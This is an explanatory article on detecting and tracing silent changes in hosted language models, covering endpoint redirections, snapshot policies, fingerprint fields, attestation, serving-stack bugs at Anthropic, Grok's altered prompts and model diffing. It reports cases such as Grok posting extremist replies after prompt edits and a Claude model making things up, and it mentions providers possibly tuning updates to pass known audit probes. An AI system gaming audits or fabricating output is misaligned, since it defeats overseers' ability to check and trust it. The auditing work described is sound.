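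One of the 8 changes has a known cause. According to its public changelog, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29, 2026. Programs that requested version 0.3 of a model with 7 billion weights then got answers from a different model with twice as many. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls this a silent redirection "though with a public announcement", which is fair because customers who didn't read the changelog had no other sign of it. Two more of the 8 changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so the other two hosts may have made a similar swap.

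An endpoint can also differ from the model it is named after as soon as it launches. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's published weights. They ran the weights at full and at 16-bit precision, and failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Azure, Together AI, DeepInfra and Anyscale passed.

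Only Fireworks and Together AI had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers, so 10 of the 11 failures were at companies that had disclosed none. Together AI passed despite using quantization. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. He disclosed this and said the company did not see the results before publication.) Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than those from Meta's weights, which a different sampling setting could cause, so the difference doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

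Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none. Alarms that frequent are more likely to come from requests reaching machines that behave differently than from repeated model changes. DeepInfra had passed all the Llama tests the year before, so a host's good result for one model is weak evidence about its other endpoints later.

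In December, the same system flagged an endpoint at a company called Parasail. This time the company explained that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Nothing suggests that the weights changed.

### What providers promise to hold fixed

Together AI's redirection and Parasail's hardware switch both left the model's name unchanged. Whether such a change breaks a promise depends on what the name was supposed to keep constant, and the large developers differ on that.

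The model behind an alias is meant to change over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind "chat-latest" on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The entries give a date but little detail about how the answers differ, and OpenAI recommends other model names for production use.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a snapshot locks in one version of a model so that its performance and behavior remain consistent. The only name listed there is gpt-6-astra, which has no date, so customers can't tell from the name whether the model behind it could change. In its developer reference, OpenAI warns that behavior may change between snapshots and advises customers to pin a version and run their own evaluations.

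A provider can repair a model without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same names and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Any image test from the first three days now describes a system that is no longer available.

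OpenAI also runs the harness for customers of its Agents API, a service for building agents. On October 30, it changed a default in that harness so that long histories are now condensed in the background while the agent keeps working. A model name could not have recorded this change because it identifies only the model.

Anthropic distinguishes most clearly between the weights and the rest of the system. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and "configuration" behind a model ID never change, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Anthropic also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, so it evidently defines "configuration" narrowly. If a model's behavior changes under the same ID, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

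Anthropic expects such differences to be minor. They probably are for most users, but a biology laboratory that used Fable 5 every day would be unlikely to consider the August 2026 retraining of its biology filter minor. In 2025, Anthropic had said more simply that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. The newer wording is probably more accurate, though less reassuring.

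The format of a name can also mislead. On Anthropic's own endpoint, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, and says it is a common misconception that these undated names switch to newer snapshots.

Google makes the weakest promise of the three, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". It switches names ending in "latest" to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. It can withdraw preview models on two weeks' notice, and it describes its experimental models as not stable.

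A small experiment from June 2026 shows that a model's behavior can change while its version string stays the same. An independent tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own endpoint and through OpenRouter. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model complied with 12% of the requests at Google and 57% through OpenRouter. OpenRouter reported the same dated version of the model throughout, but the compliance rate there, on a simpler measure, fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. With 100 requests per test, the standard error of that 38-point drop is about 6 points, so sampling chance can't explain it.

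The experiment covers only one preview model and one intermediary, and it can't show whether the weights, a hidden prompt or something else differed. Google's own endpoint didn't recognize the dated name. But one clear case refutes the assumption that an identical version string guarantees identical safety behavior.

### Retirement dates and system prompts

A snapshot is available only until its provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, while preview models may get about two weeks. It can act faster for safety or legal reasons. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and two of the GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half of the six months promised if these count as generally available models. A customer's program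 can look up the date in a field called shutdown_date.

According to Google's *Model versions*, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. That can take a shop's assistant offline, but the shop will notice. Together AI's redirection instead kept its customers' programs running on a model they may never have tested.

A system prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced on January 22, 2026 that a new system prompt would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The notice described the intended effect, which is less useful to an investigator than the prompt's text. If a company publishes each version of its prompt, users can compare two versions line by line and test both.

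Publishing a system prompt helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An employee who changes the live prompt without permission is unlikely to update the public copy.

### Bound and unbound claims

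In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis treated this problem formally. They start from ordinary software security, where a warning about a flaw names the exact versions that have it, so anyone can check whether their own copy is affected. But someone who reads that "GPT-4o refuses such requests" may not be able to find out which system the tester used.

They call the missing property "referential stability". Let i be a name, such as gpt-4o, and let c stand for the circumstances of one request, including its time, user and region. Write r(i; c) for the configuration that answers. The name is stable over a context C if

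r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C.

Whether a model name is stable depends on the customer, the period and the region. A name might be stable for one customer over an afternoon but not for all customers over a year. It might also be stable in the United States while users in Europe get a version with a different filter.

A claim about a system is "bound" if the name it uses is stable over the context in which people want to rely on the claim, and if the name still leads to a system. Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but nobody can later use the name to recover that system. Retirement also unbinds a claim. After January 14, 2027, a finding about the GPT-4.1 snapshot will no longer refer to anything on OpenAI's standard endpoint, even if the snapshot never changed while it was available.

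Suppose one tester reports that a model refuses 95% of requests for help with fraud, and a second tester measures 60%. The first tester may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested different systems under the same name, in which case both figures can be right. Similarly, a safety test of Llama on one host supports a claim about another host only if both serve the same system, and the 11 failures Gao and colleagues found show that this isn't a safe assumption.

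Ristea and Mavroudis compare the ways to name a version in Git, a system that programmers use to store successive versions of their files. A branch name follows the newest version. A tag marks one version, such as a release, but somebody can move it. A commit hash can't move, because Git calculates it from the content, and different content gives a different hash. In these terms, an alias works like a branch and a snapshot like a tag, but customers of hosted models have nothing that works like a commit hash.

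### What 69,600 readings of one field show

Responses from OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface carry a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI supplies the value, and it isn't calculated from the model's answers, so it isn't a behavioral fingerprint despite its name. OpenAI has told developers to treat a change in the field as a sign that the system has changed.

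Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 11,600 readings for each of six model names, in batches of 100 identical requests. They kept the prompt, account, temperature (zero) and random seed (a number that makes sampling more repeatable) constant, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
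|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The chance that two randomly picked readings match is no higher than the share of the most common value, so readings from the GPT-4.1 alias match at most 7.2% of the time. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice and compared two readings would therefore conclude that the system had changed more than 90% of the time, and more than 80% of the time even with the steadiest snapshot.

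The field still seems to carry some information about which model is answering, mixed with a lot of information about something else. The gpt-4o alias and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, which were 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. OpenAI's documentation states that the alias points to that snapshot, so the overlap is expected. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name.

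Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names leads to a stable configuration. This is hard to reconcile with the logprob monitor, which followed OpenAI's endpoints for 6.9 endpoint-years and flagged no changes. One of those endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which later returned 129 different values.

The published logprob record for that snapshot runs from June to December 2025, and the readings of the field began in March 2026, so OpenAI could have started changing its systems more often in between. A simpler explanation is that the field may change when the behavior doesn't. If OpenAI gives each group of servers or each software build its own value, a request can reach any of dozens of them and get practically the same answer.

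Under the study's definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a count of values can't show that the differences are material. OpenAI has never publicly documented exactly what the field means. The study firmly establishes that nobody can use the field to tie a safety claim to a system, but it is much weaker evidence that the systems behind a snapshot behaved differently.

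The logprob monitor can also miss differences, because it compares averages from neighboring days. Suppose half of all requests reach servers where a token has a logprob of −1.0, and half reach servers where it is −1.2. The average over 24 hourly requests will be about −1.1 on both days, so the monitor will find no change, although two customers may get slightly different systems at the same moment. It would also miss a slow drift. Both results could be correct if OpenAI's requests rotate through many slightly different configurations whose overall mix stays about the same.

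A researcher could test this directly by recording the logprobs along with the field, grouping the responses by the field's value, and using a permutation test to check whether the groups differ. If they don't, the rotation is harmless for most purposes. GPT-4.1 is well suited to this test because OpenAI's own interface returns its logprobs, but the model shuts down in January. OpenAI has also deprecated the field, and its newer Responses interface, which GPT-6 models need for calling tools, doesn't include it.

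### What a full version record would contain

A better record would list each component separately, so two people could see which parts of their systems match. For the shop's assistant, it might look like this.

| Component | What to record | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the files | The model's host |
| Serving stack | Software build, numerical precision, type of chip, routing rules | The model's host |
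| System prompt | The full text, including anything the provider adds | The shop, and the provider for hidden text |
| Tools | The descriptions that the model reads, and the version of each tool's code | The shop |
| Retrieval index | The date and hash of the copy in use | The shop |
| Filters | The version and threshold of each classifier | Whoever runs the filter |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits | The shop, and the provider for defaults |

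The shop can already record a good part of this. OpenAI has incidentally made prompts easier to track. It plans to shut down its service for storing reusable prompts on November 30, 2026, and has told customers to move the text into their own code, where it gets a version history along with the rest of the program.

The shop should log the time and the model name returned with each answer, not just record the model at each release. If a filter sends one question in a hundred to a weaker model, a note that the assistant "runs on Fable 5" will be wrong for that question, which may be the one somebody later investigates. Knowing the time at least lets an investigator look for a matching entry in the provider's changelog.

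A hash can show that two files differ, but not by how much. Changing a single weight gives a completely new hash, as does replacing the whole model. Like OpenAI's field, a record that is too detailed would have a new value for every batch of servers, and no two tests would ever count as tests of the same system. Each safety claim should therefore name the components it depends on. A test of whether the model refuses to help with fraud depends on the weights, the system prompt and the filters. It probably doesn't depend on which of two chips the model runs on, and the tester can check by running the test on both.

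### Proving which system answered

All of these records rely on the provider to report its own components truthfully. Ristea and Mavroudis describe attestation, which can reduce that reliance. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates software from the rest of the machine. When the model starts, the provider commits to particular weights and a serving configuration. The hardware then issues a signed report that ties this configuration to a secret key, and the system signs each answer with that key. An auditor can check the signature and compare the report with the one from the original safety test without seeing the weights.

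If the provider changes any part that the attestation report covers, the report changes too. Attestation would reveal routine updates, different versions for different regions, and even an update that the provider had tuned to look unchanged on known tests. A filter or router that runs outside the protected part could still change without changing the report.

The auditor still has to trust the provider to some extent, because Ristea and Mavroudis assume that it sets up the environment honestly and can't tamper with it afterward unnoticed. A provider that controlled the whole chain, including the hardware's signatures, could defeat the scheme. They also point out that the scheme requires suitable chips, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. It also works only if the provider agrees to take part.

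Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that it ran a model with a particular hash on a particular input, without revealing anything else about the model. The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, by 2024 a system called zkLLM took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights, and its proofs were about 200 kilobytes. That is much faster, for a model almost 200 times larger, but still far too slow for a chatbot whose users expect an answer in seconds. A provider could perhaps prove a small random sample of its answers instead.

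TOPLOC, a method from 2025, greatly reduces the work by using a kind of hash that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but it still needs the provider's cooperation.

Without that cooperation, outsiders have to keep comparing answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probe set in two to catch a provider that treats known probes differently. Anyone can see and rerun the public half. The auditor keeps the other half secret, replaces it periodically, and sends it from varied accounts and locations so that it blends in with ordinary traffic. If the secret probes show a change but the public ones don't, the provider has probably adapted to the public ones.

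Providers can make the easiest improvements. Chauvin asks them to disclose every change to a model or its infrastructure, and to return logprobs at least for open-weight and older models. He makes an exception for the most advanced closed models because logprobs can help others copy them, and researchers have used them to extract part of a commercial model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no logprobs, which rules out logprob tracking. It also doesn't let customers set the temperature, so B3IT can't use the near-zero temperature that makes it so sensitive.

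## How do developers trace a change to its source?

Unlike its customers, a provider can hash the weights on its servers to check whether they have changed, read every prompt in full and undo its own updates. Tracing a fault can still take weeks. In 2025, Anthropic explained a decline in the quality of Claude's answers six weeks after the first fault appeared. In 2026, it took seven weeks to explain similar complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent. The weights did not cause the problems in either case, and xAI says the same about the worst of the 2025 outbursts from its chatbot, Grok.

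### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's endpoint, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic's router began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, and the share grew to a peak of 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

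The routing was also "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it. Suppose every user sends 50 messages and 0.8% of all messages are misrouted. If the router chose a server independently for each message, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, but rarely more than two. If it kept each user on one server, 0.8% of users would get 50 bad answers and the rest would get none. Real traffic was somewhere in between, which helps explain why some people complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

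On August 25, engineers installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers. An optimization there occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a particular chip. Claude picks each token from the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of usually 99% or 99.9%. To find these candidates quickly, the TPU servers used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. If a token with a probability of 97% is dropped, the software scales the remaining 3% up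 to 100%, so a token that should appear 1% of the time appears a third of the time.

This fault existed before the complaints began. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. By August 2025, they had traced the disappearance to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. On August 26, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the faulty shortcut.

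| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Bedrock and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus), to September 2 (Sonnet) | Unaffected |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 4 (Haiku), to September 12 (Opus) | Unaffected |

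The symptoms differed by platform because each fault was in a part of the serving stack that only some requests used. A customer who got Thai characters from Anthropic's endpoint but not from Bedrock had fair evidence that the model's weights hadn't changed, since both platforms were supposed to serve the same weights.

The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Engineers confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and inferred it on Opus 3 because users' reports fitted the pattern. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, still listed only two faults on September 9 and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate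 them.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The small share of affected requests must also have made the decline harder to detect. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions, Claude normally gets 80% right, and a wrongly routed question is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score falls by 0.16 points, far less than its standard error of about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the score would have fallen by 3.2 points, but only if the evaluation ran in that hour and its questions went through the customers' router. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

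Privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers had only limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

A narrower test might have worked better than a more sensitive evaluation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised that there seemed to be no unit tests, which are automatic checks of single parts of a program. A unit test could have compared approximate with exact top-k on many lists of numbers, without a model's later processing masking any errors. The test would have needed to include the batch sizes that triggered the fault.

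Undoing the August 26 rewrite stopped the symptoms because it restored the workaround. If the engineers had stopped there, the faulty shortcut would have remained, and another rewrite could have exposed it again. They instead switched to an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed. Similarly, undoing the load-balancing change would presumably have cut the share of misrouted requests to roughly its original 0.8% without fixing the router.

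### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness, a program that sends Claude the instructions, the conversation so far and various settings, and carries out the edits and commands Claude returns. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces that spring's complaints about quality to three changes in this program and two related products. Customers who used their own software to call the models through Anthropic's endpoint were unaffected.

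| Change | Shipped in 2026 | Undone or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that influences how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic added several reminders that users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default of medium.

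Claude normally gets its earlier reasoning back on every turn, so it can see why it made an edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, after an idle hour, a bug made the program discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also kept the server from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

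Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug at first because two unrelated experiments interfered. One changed how messages queued on servers that only Anthropic's staff used. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the surrounding repositories, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

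The system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from these limits. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing individual lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits.

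Anthropic does not report how many tasks that evaluation contained or how many other evaluations showed no drop. If Claude normally solves 70% of the tasks and the limits lower that rate by 3 percentage points, a comparison with 500 tasks per prompt has a standard error of 2.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 3,800 tasks per prompt, or fewer if both prompts run on the same tasks. A single 3% drop among a dozen evaluations could easily be luck, though finding it on two models makes that less likely. Removing one line from a prompt is an easy precaution either way.

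### Why they looked like one decline

The three changes affected different sessions at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of sessions normally go badly. Medium effort adds 3 percentage points in the 80% of sessions that use the default. The deletion bug adds 20 points in the 15% of sessions with an idle hour, and the length limits add 3 points in all sessions.

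| Dates | Default effort, no idle hour | Default effort, idle hour | High effort, no idle hour | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| March 4 to 25 | 13% | 13% | 10% | 12.4% |
| March 26 to April 6 | 13% | 33% | 10% | 15.4% |
| April 7 to 9 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 13% |
| April 10 to 15 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| April 16 to 19 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The overall failure rate varies by a few points. It is 13% both in the days after April 7 and in the days after April 16, for unrelated reasons. The rate for sessions with an idle hour is much more useful to an engineer, because it jumps from 13% to 33% on March 26, the day of the faulty release.

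A user at high effort who never took a break would have seen nothing wrong until April 16 and might have thought other users were imagining the problem. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

### An analysis from one customer's logs

Before Anthropic gave its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed on GitHub a widely noticed analysis of Claude Code's session logs. Claude wrote the text from the logs, and benvanik (2026) posted it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

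Up to February 12, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made. After March 8, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis attributes these changes to a loss of reasoning. Its estimate of reasoning length fell by about 67% by late February. The estimate is based on a signature attached to each reasoning block, which closely tracked the true length where both were available.

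The postmortem supports the general idea, since two of Anthropic's three changes reduced the reasoning that Claude produced or could still access. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms align closely with the three causes, though not every claim has been verified. The dates fit less well, because reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest change in the postmortem. Estimated reasoning was about 560 characters per block in the first days of March and about 600 after March 12, so the estimates show little effect from the lower default effort. The logs end before the length limits took effect and include only the first week of the deletion bug.

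The analysis focuses mostly on early March, when reasoning gradually disappeared from the logs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change only hid the reasoning. He attributed the February drop to the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9, when the model began to set the length of its own reasoning. If he is right, the largest shift in the logs came with a new model and a new way of thinking, and the postmortem doesn't cover that shift.

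The user's work had also changed. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,160 edits in the 14 days of the good period and about 14,400 in the next 23 days, more than seven times as many per day. According to the text, the user deliberately expanded in early March from at most three concurrent sessions to ten or more across ten projects. Different projects may well need fewer reads per edit, and nobody reran the earlier tasks on the later system to check.

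Another claim is that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy. Before early March, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest, and afterward it was 8.8 times as long. But the highest value in the later period, at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 samples, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., from 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again. Anthropic denies purposely degrading its models, and these logs are poor evidence that it did.

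One suspected cause remains unconfirmed. Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Posting as bcherny, he reported that Claude had made things up on turns where it did no reasoning and had been right on turns where it reasoned at length. He suspected that the problem came from letting the model choose how long to think, and suggested switching that feature off. The user did so and soon reported more poor results. Five transcripts are too few to establish the cause, but none of the three listed causes clearly accounts for them.

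### Grok's altered prompts

Grok replies to people who mention it in posts on X. In February 2025, it briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI engineering lead said an employee had added an instruction to do this, and that the company removed it after users pointed it out.

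The "white genocide" answers in May had a similar origin. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that somebody changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. When the same subject comes up in conversations unrelated to it, the cause is probably something all those conversations share, and a system prompt is an obvious candidate. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

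In its statement on the July incident, xAI traces the bot's extremist posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that ran before a post reached the bot, adding 11 obsolete instructions to the prompt. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update. Other services that used Grok models were unaffected, which is good evidence against a fault in the weights.

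xAI used ablation to narrow the cause to three lines of instructions for the bot: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, the bot echoed extremist posts when it replied in threads that contained them. xAI deleted the added instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to check that the problem was gone.

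Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed the published prompt over the July 4 weekend, adding a line that told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. This line is another possible cause, but xAI's statement does not mention it. The company could have separated the effects of the line and the 11 obsolete instructions by running the same threads with neither, with each one alone and with both, but it published no such comparison. Both may have contributed. Separate code added the obsolete instructions, so someone reading the prompt on GitHub probably wouldn't have found them.

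Later that month, xAI corrected its new model, Grok 4, for a different reason. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and links to the fix. xAI changed the prompt even though the problem came from the web, so a successful fix doesn't by itself identify the source of a problem.

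### Narrowing down the cause

If the shop's assistant gets worse, its engineers can start by sorting the complaints by product, platform, software version and date, then dividing the number of complaints in each group by the number of sessions in that group.

| Pattern in the failure rate | Likely place to look |
|---|---|
| One product fails, while others using the same model are fine | Harness or system prompt |
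| One hosting platform fails, while another with the same model is fine | Serving stack |
| Only people with a certain version of the program have trouble | That release |
| Everything gets worse on the same day | Weights, a shared filter or the measurement |

These patterns are only leads. They are clearest when a failure has a definite date and when the groups send similar requests.

Next, the engineers can send some of the failing questions straight to the model's endpoint, without the harness. If the answers are good, the weights are probably fine, but a few good answers can't rule out a rare fault. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests has a 45% chance of not appearing in 100 independent calls, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 370. If routing is sticky, each call needs to be a separate conversation.

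Developers can compare the complete requests that the harness sent before and after the trouble began. The three Claude Code changes affected an effort setting, an instruction to discard reasoning, and a line in the prompt, all of which the program sent to Anthropic's servers. A plain text comparison of two recorded requests would have revealed any of these changes, as long as one request came from an affected session. It would also have revealed Grok's 11 instructions if the log kept the prompt as the model received it. It would not have revealed Claude's 2025 faults, which arose after the request had left the customer's program. If two requests are identical but the answers differ by more than the usual variation, the next place to look is the provider's side.

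To confirm that a component caused the change, developers restore its old version, keep everything else the same, and rerun the same requests several times. With 16 releases, they can find the first bad one in four tests by testing the middle release and discarding half of the list each time. This search works only if there is a single fault and the test detects it reliably.

Overlapping faults easily mislead developers because fixing one removes only part of the problem. In the invented Claude Code figures, restoring high effort on March 30 would have lowered the overall failure rate from 15.4% to 13%. Someone expecting a return to 10% might have decided that effort wasn't the cause and lowered it again. A partial improvement is a reason to keep the fix and look for other causes. The size of the improvement can also depend on which other changes are still in place.

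Engineers should trace the change on the version that customers use. Anthropic concluded that more of its staff should use the exact public build. Engineers should also check that the fix reached customers. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced that it had removed them.

Developers who suspect the prompt can reasonably start by removing one line at a time, but this can miss lines that have the same effect. If either of two lines is enough to make a bot echo its users, removing one leaves the other in place, so both look harmless. Adding each line by itself to the old prompt would reveal its effect. Other lines do harm only together. Anthropic, for example, says that its length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testing every combination of Grok's 11 instructions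 would take 2,048 prompts, so engineers would more sensibly remove lines in groups, then split up the groups whose removal changes the bot's behavior.

Much of this work is easier when changes don't arrive together. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. If a random 5% of users get a change first, developers may be able to see its effect even while other things are going wrong.

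### When the weights did change

When new weights cause a change, engineers have no line of code to delete. They can stop the damage by restoring the old weights, but they still won't know what the new training did. Research on this question is called model diffing. As *Model Diffing* explains, researchers hope to review a model by looking at how it differs from one already in use, much as programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it.

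Most of this work compares the models' internals. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break these lists into features, patterns that correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or tone. A crosscoder is a program that learns one set of features for two models at once.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to find features that both models share, which are the least useful ones for this purpose. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve some features for each model:

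activations of model A ≈ shared features + features reserved for A

activations of model B ≈ shared features + features reserved for B

Researchers trained a program on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of two models, without specifying what it should look for. In a comparison of Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, it found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers then used a technique called steering, which strengthens or weakens features while a model is writing. Censorship in Qwen's answers rose and fell with the strength of the Communist Party feature, so the feature evidently influenced the behavior.

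Steering resembles reverting a component. If an updated model has started to flatter its users, engineers can weaken a suspicious feature and see whether the flattery stops. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but they didn't test this. They compared models from different developers, which differ far more than two versions of one model do. In an artificial test with known answers, their method found more of the features that belonged to only one model than ordinary crosscoders did, but it also wrongly assigned more shared features to a single model. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one.

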